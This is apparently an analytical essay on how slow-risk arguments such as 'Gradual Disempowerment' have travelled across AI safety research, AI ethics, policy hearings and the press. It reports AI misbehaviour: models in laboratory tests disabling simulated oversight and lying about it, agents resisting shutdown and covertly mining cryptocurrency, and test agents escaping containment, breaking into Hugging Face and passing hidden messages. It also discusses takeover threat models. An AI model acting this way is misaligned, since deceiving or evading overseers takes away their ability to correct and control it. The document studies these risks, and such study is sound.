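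This matters for the study's main result, that 83.1% of co-author links stay within one field. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. Those two figures produce an overall rate of 83.1% if only links among safety and ethics authors are counted. (The overall rate is higher than either because a link between the fields counts against both groups but only once in the total.) The 83.1% therefore seems to leave out the links of mixed authors, who make up half the network. The separation among the remaining authors is real, since only about half of their links would have stayed within one field if they had chosen collaborators without regard to field.

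The evidence that a few people connect the fields is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In any such network, most of the shortest chains pass through the few people with the most co-authors, whatever the researchers at either end work on.

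Their figures on distance also show a less stark divide than their word "schism" suggests. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are random. Yet only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

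### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of papers rather than their co-authorship. They had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly the paper engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They then sorted the papers into four modes of engagement by whether each score was high or low. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

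| Mode | What it involves | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or no discussion of the other field's positions | 3,373 | about 96% | about 95% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Both fields' concerns, without their disagreements | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Radical confrontation | Direct engagement that rejects the other field's outlook | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |
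| Critical bridging | Direct engagement that looks for common problems and admits disagreement | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, but only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers do so. About 25% of ethics papers mention AI safety at all, while about 40% of safety papers mention AI ethics, usually in passing. The objections to AI safety therefore come from a small part of what ethics researchers publish at their own conferences. Some critics write elsewhere, as Gebru did in Wired when she attacked effective altruism's influence on AI safety. Most other ethics researchers work on subjects such as fair rankings, and their papers don't show what they think about loss of control.

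The exact counts are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the language model. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own ratings where those reasons persuaded them, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures therefore partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were. A different classifier might move many papers between the three small groups, but it would hardly turn 95% disengagement into widespread engagement.

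Papers that engage with the other field tend to focus on values and governance. About 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning or finding out what people value, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging and confrontational papers often discuss the same thing and disagree about it. For example, a bridging paper might train a model on a particular community's values, while a confrontational one might argue that nobody can combine contested values into a single target. Technical work is almost absent from both groups. None of their papers deal with making systems robust to errors and attacks, compared with about a fifth of disengaged papers.

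Supporters of the bridge view can point out that the fields already overlap on the topics that slow-risk arguments cover. Roughly 15% of the papers in each of the three small groups discuss how competition undermines safety, which is the central idea of structural risk, and they largely agree that it does. Supporters of the dilution view can answer that the fields overlap only where nobody is doing technical alignment work, so more contact would pull people toward values and policy.

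The data don't fully support the second inference, because nobody followed individual researchers to see whether they gave up technical work. The scoring rules also contribute to the pattern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the language model that a technical paper combining a fairness measure with a robustness method doesn't integrate the fields unless it connects the two as concerns of each field. Such papers therefore tend to fall in the disengaged group.

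Another result is more awkward for the bridge view, which depends on ethics researchers caring about work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted the risks in the ethics literature and recorded bias in automated decisions 843 times, the surveillance and algorithmic management of workers 22 times, and job displacement, unemployment and wage polarization together only 15 times. Their method allowed just a few categories per paper, so it probably missed minor themes. Even so, most people at FAccT and AIES don't write about mass replacement of workers.

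When the critics write about work, they may have different concerns from the bridge-builders. Five of the 32 confrontational papers discuss the AI industry's exploitation of labor, compared with one of the 59 bridging papers. About eight bridging papers discuss AI's potential to destabilize the economy, compared with one confrontational paper. The numbers are small enough that the pattern could be chance, but it would make sense if the critics were thinking of the people who label data for low pay today and the bridge-builders were thinking of jobs that might disappear. *Gradual Disempowerment* belongs with the second group.

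Public oversight might be a better issue on which to find allies. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers and 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields discuss questions such as independent audits and enforceable authority over companies, but only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics does. Safety researchers who want stronger oversight might therefore do well to approach the confrontational critics, who are less polite about AI safety but want some of the same powers for regulators.

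*Gradual Disempowerment* is distinctive in arguing that faithful AI systems could serve institutions that no longer need people, but this claim has hardly entered the exchange. Of the fifteen themes that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified, the rarest is that safe individual systems don't add up to a safe whole. Only six papers discuss it, and they are mostly about AI systems that collude or fail together, which is a narrower concern.

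### Citations and acquaintances

Neither study can show whether *Gradual Disempowerment* changed any of this. Roytburg and Miller left out the 2025 proceedings of ICML, where a version of the paper appeared, because the conference archives didn't yet include them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they collected their papers on July 9, 2025, less than six months after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, although many of the ethics papers they cite are from AIES that October. They don't compare engagement before and after the paper. They also don't cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, even though their article is about bringing the two fields together and Kasirzadeh has written about slow catastrophe herself.

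Citations at the two ethics conferences would be more direct evidence. FAccT's 2025 papers came out too soon after *Gradual Disempowerment* to tell us much. AIES in October 2025 and both conferences in 2026 are a fairer test, but it is still unclear how many of their papers cite *Gradual Disempowerment*. The number alone would be weak evidence, because a citation is a noisy sign of how readers received a work. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship partly for this reason. An ethics researcher might cite the paper for its claim that people could lose their influence permanently, or only because "disempowerment" is a convenient word for chatbots' effects on students.

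Some of the people involved already knew one another. David Krueger co-wrote a FAccT paper on monitoring AI agents in 2024, and that year he and Kasirzadeh were among many contributors to a long survey of unsolved problems in the safety of language models. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both contributed to a report on risks from interacting AI systems that appeared in February 2025, a few weeks after *Gradual Disempowerment*. If Kasirzadeh or her collaborators take up the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that will be weak evidence that it can reach ethics researchers who have never worked with anyone in AI safety, because these relationships were under way before it appeared.

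## What reached policymakers

Three questions help show how far slow-risk arguments have got with governments. Does an official document or hearing use the term "gradual disempowerment"? Does it include the mechanism, in which losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another? Has anybody acted on the argument, for example by passing a rule or funding work they wouldn't otherwise have funded?

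The term matters least, because officials can describe the mechanism in other words or use the term for something milder. Action matters most but is the hardest to attribute. Legislators who limit AI in public offices, for example, could be acting on either the familiar concern or the new one.

### From a category to a footnote

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned a scientific review of AI risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January, the same month as *Gradual Disempowerment*, and already separated "active" from "passive" loss of control. In active scenarios, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive ones, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee meaningfully, or that leave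 people little incentive to try. The report noted that researchers had paid most attention to active scenarios that nobody intends.

So slow loss of control was officially recognized before Kulveit and colleagues could have had any influence on that. The passive version is also narrower than theirs. Suppose a ministry lets an AI system divide up its budget. In the passive scenario, no official can follow the system's reasoning, so clearer explanations or slower decisions would help. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, officials could understand and approve every decision, and the ministry might still neglect citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed.

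The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning the effects of deploying AI widely across society. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, along with unreliable output, and puts labor markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. A footnote sets aside passive loss of control, which it describes as over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions, and refers readers to the section on autonomy. None of these sections uses the term "gradual disempowerment".

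This arrangement separates parts of the argument that depend on each other. Under malfunctions, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control broadly enough to include cases where people could regain control only at extreme cost. That definition might cover a country that had handed most of its administration to AI. But they also say such a scenario requires a system able to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a setting that gives it the chance. An obedient system that does a clerk's job well has no such propensity. The central case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which nothing malfunctions, therefore falls outside the category.

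The labor section does contain the paper's main premise, as one side of a dispute among economists. Some expect modest effects, while others argue that wages and employment could fall a great deal if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. In the studies that Bengio and colleagues review, AI has had no visible effect on overall employment so far, though young workers in exposed occupations have fared worse. Bengio and colleagues describe the problem for policymakers as helping workers through disruption without stalling productivity. Some of the measures they list, such as pacing deployment and favoring AI that creates new tasks for people, would also keep workers necessary for longer. But they present these measures as ways to help workers adjust, and don't ask how a government might treat workers whose taxes it didn't need.

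The autonomy section mostly covers psychological effects on individuals. One study found that clinicians were about 6% worse at spotting tumors unaided after some months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The section also discusses companion chatbots and emotional dependence at length. These are real effects on autonomy, but someone who thinks clearly and has never used a chatbot can still lose a job and the bargaining power that came with it. The proposed remedies, such as teaching people to use AI well and testing employees for over-reliance, wouldn't restore that power.

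The review has no section on the state. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the wider impacts that the review covers, but no heading in the risk chapter is about it. A labor minister could read about wages, an education minister about critical thinking, and a security official about models that resist shutdown. Separate sections make Kulveit's shell game easy, because each reader could reasonably conclude that the other two subjects were someone else's responsibility.

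Bengio and colleagues bring these ideas together once, in a paragraph on gaps in the evidence. They cite Kasirzadeh's work for the possibility that damage to individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until it crosses some threshold. They call this highly speculative and say that nobody has methods for detecting it. The passage keeps the idea of reinforcement, but the process starts with individuals losing autonomy rather than with institutions replacing workers.

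Ignorance of the argument is unlikely to explain this. The writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, along with Kasirzadeh and the paper's most detailed critic, Tom Davidson. Carina Prunkl, who wrote with Whittlestone on the near-term and long-term labels, was one of the two lead writers. The contributor list doesn't show who wrote or cut any sentence, and the document as a whole doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views.

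A better explanation is that the document was meant to synthesize scientific evidence. Some exists for active loss of control. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Nobody has a comparable test for a government losing interest in its citizens. The subject may therefore be in a footnote more because it is hard to measure than because the writers didn't take it seriously. The writers also make no policy recommendations, so the third question, about action, applies only to their readers.

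Structural risk in the broader sense fared better. Bengio and colleagues explain that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose market share to a less careful rival, and that AI's harms often fall on people who had no part in the transaction. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for in 2019. But competition in this account mostly weakens safeguards against malfunction and misuse, rather than making firms replace staff they would have liked to keep.

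The new edition also did little to bring AI ethics and AI safety together. The writing group included slow-risk researchers, but it left out most of the topics that ethics researchers usually study. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, and the writers dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They hoped to complement other bodies that deal with the omitted topics, including a United Nations panel.

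### An agenda, a code and an inquiry

Research agendas show what officials and scientists want to learn next. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting on AI safety, and its results appeared in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In it, two of the lead writers, Casper and Mindermann (2026), describe the document as a consensus on technical research and "not a policy document". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

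The main change from the previous year is that societal resilience is now one of four main areas of research, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. Resilience here means preparing society for failures and misuse, for example by patching software faster and responding to incidents. These measures help a society absorb a shock, but they don't address the slow risk that AI will work as intended and gradually make people unnecessary.

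In the section on AI agents in the economy, by contrast, Casper and Mindermann say that worries about reliability and security hold back adoption, so progress on them would enable innovation as well as protect people. Kulveit and colleagues would agree that unreliable agents are a problem, but more reliable ones would also replace workers sooner. The consensus comes closer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument when it discusses AI companies. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, and their staff may struggle to understand and verify the arrangement. This is passive loss of control inside a company, but the consensus proposes technical research on how to check the AI overseers.

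The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. In EU law, "systemic" refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose AI, whatever the cause, so the classification doesn't show that structural arguments shaped the code.

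The code's definition of loss of control, quoted in the safety-engineering paper *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, which suggests that the drafters were not thinking of a country's dependence on a model. A lawyer might still argue that a country has lost the ability to shut down a model if its hospitals and tax office would stop working without it.

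A practical reason for this is that a company can test whether its model resists being switched off, but not whether a finance ministry will stop caring about wage earners. Google DeepMind's researchers left structural risks out of their safety plan for much the same reason. Any code addressed to developers will favor the parts of the problem they can examine, and they mostly can't examine the mechanism that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

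Even the direct version of loss of control is not an established priority for every official body. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that South Korea's AI safety institute includes it in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence and recommends continued monitoring. Institutes with limited staff are unlikely to take on a slower and less measurable version first.

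The Canadian Senate's human rights committee, which studied AI between February and May 2026, started with entirely different concerns. The executive summary of its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, covers workplace surveillance, algorithmic discrimination, the lack of meaningful accountability, and inequalities that AI may deepen for marginalized communities. The committee also thought AI could reduce entry-level work for young people, though it found the net effect on jobs inconclusive.

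Almost every item on that list also appears in arguments about gradual disempowerment, but the summary doesn't use the term or describe the mechanism. It treats lost jobs as a threat to economic security and equality, which they are, but not to people's influence over the state. The senators propose an approach to AI based on human rights, which, like votes, depend on officials and courts to uphold them. Supporters of the bridge view could see the senators as ready to hear the disempowerment argument. The inquiry also shows that legislators can reach these subjects through AI ethics alone, without concluding that any harm would be permanent.

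The European Parliament came closer to a remedy that Kulveit and colleagues would recognize. On November 12, 2026, it adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in EU institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (The Brussels Times, 2026), members said that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. Keeping people in charge of political decisions would preserve some of the state's dependence on them. But the same members wanted to use AI in lawmaking and to scale up European AI technology. The responsibility they defended means that voters should have a human to hold to account, and an official could meet that standard by signing whatever the system recommended.

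### One hearing, two warnings

Editing may remove an argument from a document drafted by a committee, but a hearing shows what happens when someone makes the argument in person. On the afternoon of March 9, 2026, at the start of a study of AI, the Canadian House of Commons' industry committee heard one warning about a direct danger and another about a slow one (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026).

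Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada, warned directly that AI agents had begun to steal passwords and modify themselves to avoid shutdown. He said an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba had secretly arranged to mine cryptocurrency, though its engineers had given it an unrelated goal. He called such incidents precursors to agents that could permanently escape human control. He wanted an immediate moratorium on the latest generation of agents, monitoring of Canada's networks, emergency exercises, and a Canadian effort to convene treaty talks.

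Duvenaud, who spoke next, agreed about loss of control but turned to another challenge. He said AI was on track to replace people in almost all important white-collar and decision-making roles within roughly five to ten years, and later to make almost everyone economically obsolete for good. Workers would permanently lose their bargaining power, and citizens, no longer necessary for growth, would become "troublesome wards of the state". He told the members to expect much less responsive governments, because "the need for human labour by the state aligns the state with its citizens". Spending on education benefits everyone today, he said, but before long governments would have reason to put the money into data centers, power plants and robotic factories.

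He described most of the mechanism in about five minutes. He never used the term "gradual disempowerment" and left out culture and extinction, but he linked the economy to the state and insisted that the change would be permanent. By the second of the three tests, this is the best result in any of these official settings, and he co-wrote the paper.

Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, asked the first questions. She spent most of her six minutes on Tessari L'Allié's testimony. At first she heard it as a familiar problem too, and asked whether the new systems just made hackers more competent. He said yes, but that there was also a risk of losing control of the systems. "They're acting on their own," she said, checking that she had understood, and he confirmed it. She then asked Duvenaud whether he supported a permanent task force on advanced AI under the prime minister, and he said he hadn't thought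 much about it. She summarized his position as tremendous job losses and asked how soon they would come. He said it was really hard to predict.

The exchange resembles the comparison that could test Krueger's claim about persuasion, though with one listener and no controls. Dancho interpreted both warnings as problems she already knew, taking loss of control to mean hacking and permanent disempowerment to mean job losses. The first interpretation took one sentence to correct. The second was harder to correct because Duvenaud had predicted job losses, and his further point was about what they would do to the government she sat in. A question about dates gave him an opening to talk about forecasts instead. None of this shows that she missed the point, since she may have thought jobs were the part her committee could deal with.

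Duvenaud also gave the members less to do. He said that no country could do much alone to slow the process and that everyone had to adapt to AI as fast as possible or be outcompeted. Another witness that day, Dugan O'Neil of Simon Fraser University, wanted Canada to build up its own AI capacity for competitiveness and security. A member who accepted Duvenaud's account of competition but doubted that countries would coordinate globally could have left with a stronger reason to follow O'Neil's advice. Structural arguments have this weakness in national politics, and takeover warnings share it only in part, because a legislator can at least ban a dangerous kind of system at home.

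Canadian senators heard related arguments that spring. Matt Hatfield of the digital rights group OpenMedia appeared before the Senate's transport and communications committee on April 15. *AI is Coming for Canada's Democracy* (Fung, 2026) summarizes his message as a warning that, without action, AI would quietly hollow out the systems that make democracy work. His argument resembles *Gradual Disempowerment* in describing a slow harm, but his first example is AI-generated content crowding people out of the internet, which a digital rights group already had plenty of reasons to worry about.

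The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) describes another witness, who told a Senate committee that Ottawa should ban the development of artificial superintelligence to guard against both the erosion of democracy and human extinction. A ban fits only the larger danger, extinction, but pairing it with slow erosion is what supporters of the bridge view would hope for. The headline mentions only democracy, so people who read no further would learn about the proposed ban but not that extinction was one of the reasons for it.

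### Break-ins and takeover warnings

By autumn 2026, US politicians were hearing about loss of control without any slow-risk argument to introduce it. A simpler explanation for their interest is that AI systems had started escaping containment. During an internal OpenAI test, agents reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reports that OpenAI's models coordinated the breakout and also hijacked a German wiki for two months. In September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed websites to pass messages.

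Unlike the process *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, these events involved a company that ran the test, identifiable victims, and a date by which someone should have noticed. They also directly challenged the disbelief that agents could be uncontrollable, which the bridge view had offered a way to bypass.

Senator Bernie Sanders linked his own initiative to them. He arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16, saying experts would discuss the recent incident and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". He invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to Stan, nobody from the large AI companies was on the program.

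Sanders is a less clear case, though, because he had other reasons to care. In February, months before the agents escaped, he appeared at Stanford with Representative Ro Khanna at an event on whether oligarchs or the people would control the future of AI. Supporters of the bridge view could say that this concern prepared him to take the larger danger seriously. But worry about oligarchs is worry about concentrated power, which has a long history on the American left and doesn't depend on alignment research. The guests he chose for September are better known for warnings about catastrophe than for arguments about taxpayers.

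New York's city councillors heard the direct version of the argument in public. On October 5, all 51 members met as a Committee of the Whole, for the first time since 2022, to question researchers and AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, told them that on the current path humanity would probably lose control of AI and could die out. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said the company had taken days to find out about the Hugging Face break-in.

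Turner also complained about Google's contract with the Pentagon, which he said the company had signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing terms he had proposed. So questions about who commands an AI system, and on what conditions, can come up at a hearing about takeover. None of the three witnesses needed to describe the threat in terms of jobs or taxes to be heard, although two of them, Kokotajlo and Turner, attended because the council had subpoenaed them.

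This counts against the claim that policymakers need a slow account before they will listen. But the incidents may not be the only reason the direct one reached them. The EU's code and California's Senate Bill 53 both covered loss of control in 2025, before the breach at Hugging Face. *The Loss of Control Playbook* explains that the bill includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. The Bletchley Declaration had named control as an issue in 2023, and computing pioneers such as Alan Turing had worried about it decades earlier. Warnings got loss of control into the rules, and incidents then seem to have helped persuade politicians to make time for it.

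Those years of warning also make the comparison with *Gradual Disempowerment* unfair in one respect, since the paper was less than two years old when the New York council met. Direct warnings about AI had produced little binding law at a similar stage, and the slow argument may yet follow the same course. But its supporters have claimed that it is more plausible, and a more plausible argument might have been expected to spread faster.

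The best evidence that direct warnings changed a decision is still the code and the California law, both of which leave out the slow version. The evidence from 2026 is weaker. Sanders's briefing was to last an hour, and the New York council was considering ten AI bills but had not passed them. The hearing did lead to one firm decision, the plan by the council's speaker, Julie Menin, to take SpaceXAI to court for ignoring a subpoena. But the council would have wanted to defend its power to question companies whatever the subject.

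### A doom scenario on CBS

The term itself did reach a large audience that autumn. On October 19, 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment to general readers, under a headline adding that it may be the hardest to stop. In the description below the headline, CBS News uses the term, reports that researchers think the time to prepare is now, and quotes one who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The article originally carried a video in which a safety advocate warned of extinction, and by the evening of October 20, CBS News had linked it to a video about gradual disempowerment.

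Technology journalists had picked up the idea earlier. The Decoder's *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment* reports the paper's claim that humanity's future depends not only on preventing hostile AI but also on whether people's values keep guiding their social systems. That summary keeps the point that distinguishes the paper from a takeover story. But The Decoder's readers already follow AI news, whereas CBS reaches people who don't.

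The CBS headline counts against Ngo's version of the dilution view, in which the term becomes a way to avoid frightening subjects. CBS's editors called the slow scenario "doom" and suggested it might be worse than the familiar ones. The term may have lost some of its meaning by October 2026, but CBS wasn't using it as a euphemism for layoffs. The words "you've never heard of" suggest that after 21 months, the editors still assumed most of their readers didn't know the idea.

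The feature's reporter, Shaun Raviv, was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports news coverage of AI and paid for his position. This makes the feature weaker evidence that public interest had brought the subject into the mainstream, since an organization set up to produce more such coverage was partly responsible for it. The funding gives no reason to doubt the reporting, and CBS's editors still decided to publish it.

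The article also appeared two weeks after the New York hearing, when AI agents were constantly in the news. Editors who had spent the summer covering break-ins may have wanted a scenario their readers hadn't seen yet. If so, the incidents helped the slow argument too, and interest in escaped agents led people to ask about taxes and votes, which is the reverse of the order the argument's supporters describe.

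If a legislator mentioned the CBS feature in a debate, that would show that the term had reached one more policymaker. Showing that the argument had changed a decision would take more specific evidence, such as an amendment requiring a finance ministry to track how much of the state's revenue still comes from work, whose sponsor gave the loss of citizens' leverage as the reason. Duvenaud gave Canada's MPs that reason in March, and a single country could adopt such a measure on its own.

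## Urgency and credibility

A finance ministry that began tracking how much of its revenue comes from taxing work might need ten years of figures to see a trend. People who hold the dilution view doubt there is that much time. They argue that if AI systems could seize control within a few years, an argument about slow change gives policymakers a reason to wait when they should act. People who hold the bridge view answer that a slow process can also become irreversible long before anyone sees a crisis.

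Mowshowitz supports that answer by distinguishing the moment when people die from the earlier point after which nothing they might plausibly do could save them. He quotes the AI researcher Davidad, who thought extinction was 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is difficult, but that people could irrecoverably lose control within one to five years. Mowshowitz found this plausible. Writing in early 2025, he allowed that the point of no return might already have passed with the release of R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. If people could miss that point so easily, they should start early. But someone who can't tell whether it has passed also can't say how much harm another year's delay would do, and legislators have to weigh that harm against other business.

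### Which risk comes first

If abrupt loss of control comes first with probability p, work on gradual disempowerment helps only in the remaining 1 − p of cases, apart from any effect it has in lowering p. Mowshowitz describes the same order as two phases. In the first, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. They reach the second only if they succeed, and then they have to keep control of a world where AI outcompetes them at nearly everything.

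Some invented numbers show how much depends on p, the chance of an abrupt takeover. Suppose that without such a takeover, the slow process has a 50% chance of ending in permanent disempowerment. The chance of avoiding both is then (1 − p)/2. One program of work could lower the slow risk from 50% to 40%, and another could lower p by ten percentage points.

| Effect of the work | Chance of avoiding both if p = 0.2 | Chance of avoiding both if p = 0.8 |
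|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 40% | 10% |
| Slow risk falls from 50% to 40% | 48% | 12% |
| p falls by 10 points | 45% | 15% |
| Slow risk falls from 50% to 40%, and p falls by 5 points | 51% | 15% |

The slow work adds 8 points if p is 0.2 but only 2 if p is 0.8, while the takeover work adds 5 in either case. On these numbers, the dilution view is right about priorities only if takeover is fairly likely to come first. But slow work that also lowers p by 5 points adds as much as the takeover work even when p is 0.8, and most of its benefit then comes from making takeover less likely. An agreement that stopped companies from racing one another might have both effects.

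The two programs probably wouldn't be equally effective. Mowshowitz asks how people who can't coordinate to pause AI development could coordinate to stop everyone from using AI, which he considers a far harder problem. If the same effort lowered the slow risk by only 5 points, it would add 4 points when p is 0.2, and the takeover work would be the better choice at that value too.

Nobody can calculate p. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy). These figures cover different kinds of catastrophe and don't show which would come first. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

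Experts don't agree on the near future either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which three of 24 kinds of AI risk most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Power centralization, a structural concern, came second with 23.5%, slightly ahead of dangerous capabilities.

### Two forecasts from one day in November

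On November 10, 2026, two groups published very different accounts of how much time there is. One was the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

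Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of the group's model-based forecasts had given under a 4% chance to an AI-driven speedup that large by November. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Repeated shifts toward earlier dates are a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, but they also show how much one new estimate can change a forecast.

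A forecast of AI capabilities is not a forecast of takeover. Lifland and colleagues connect the two by arguing that companies are not on track to align a system with those capabilities, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Someone who agrees will probably choose a high value for p.

However, the same forecast implies that the slow problem would arrive sooner too. AI that can do all white-collar work is most of what *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes, and Duvenaud told Canada's MPs that it would replace people in such jobs in roughly five to ten years. If such AI arrives before 2028, many governments will have at most one election in which to prepare. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That would restrain competition between companies and so allow more time to address both risks.

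The other account came from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who announced a research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organizations do. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They complain that many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, assume superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

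They also doubt the usual evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because most tests use tasks whose results are easy to check. In their own first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. This is evidence against an early takeover driven by self-improving AI, but it is less relevant to clerical work, where an agent can replace a worker without doing original research.

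If Kapoor and colleagues are right, both problems are less urgent, because p is lower over the next few years and employers will replace people more slowly. But they conclude that institutions need serious reform and that resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risks. They treat alignment as only one defense among several, so their recommendations are closer to the bridge view.

They would probably disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about which obstacles to keep. A rule that only a human lawyer may give legal advice slows the spread of AI and keeps lawyers necessary. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of people protecting the status quo at the expense of progress.

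### What Duvenaud's number covers

In an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. Wiblin asked him to divide the risk between the abrupt and gradual routes, but Duvenaud gave one figure for both, so it is not an estimate of gradual disempowerment alone.

Duvenaud defined doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. The definition includes futures in which more competitive and fairly interesting beings replace humanity. He said his estimate would fall to perhaps 5 or 10% if he thought such a future was good. Most of his 70–80% estimate therefore depends on a judgment about which futures are bad. Matthew Barnett, who has defended a peaceful transfer of power to AI, could accept much of Duvenaud's forecast without sharing his alarm.

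Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, expects roughly the order of events that the dilution view relies on. He thinks the most likely future is that people become partly disempowered, and then alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. In the table's terms, that future counts toward p, because abrupt loss of control comes before the slow process has finished. Work on the slow problem could still help, but mainly by making the takeover less likely or easier to resist.

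He called ordinary research on loss of control "massively underinvested in" and did not conclude that researchers should leave alignment for later. He thought the question of how to align a whole civilization was even more neglected, but also far harder to make progress on.

The interview gives the bridge view some support on timing. Duvenaud expects the early stages to feel good for the average person, as goods and services get cheaper and better. He thinks the frightening stage begins only when people have to compete with machines for something scarce, such as land or power, and by then they may have lost the political influence to protect themselves. If that is right, a government that waits for living standards to fall will act too late.

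### Which story people believe

Supporters of slow accounts expect them to be more believable because they begin with changes people can already see. The closest to a direct comparison seems to be AI Impacts' informal poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. Arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand raised the estimates most, ahead of arguments about dangerous new agents.

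That fits Krueger's claim that people find the structural story more plausible, but the results were very noisy. In the main round of 500 people, 65% didn't change their estimates, and the average increase was about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a control, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling. An argument about multi-agent dynamics, which sounds closest to the point about competition in *Gradual Disempowerment*, was among the least effective.

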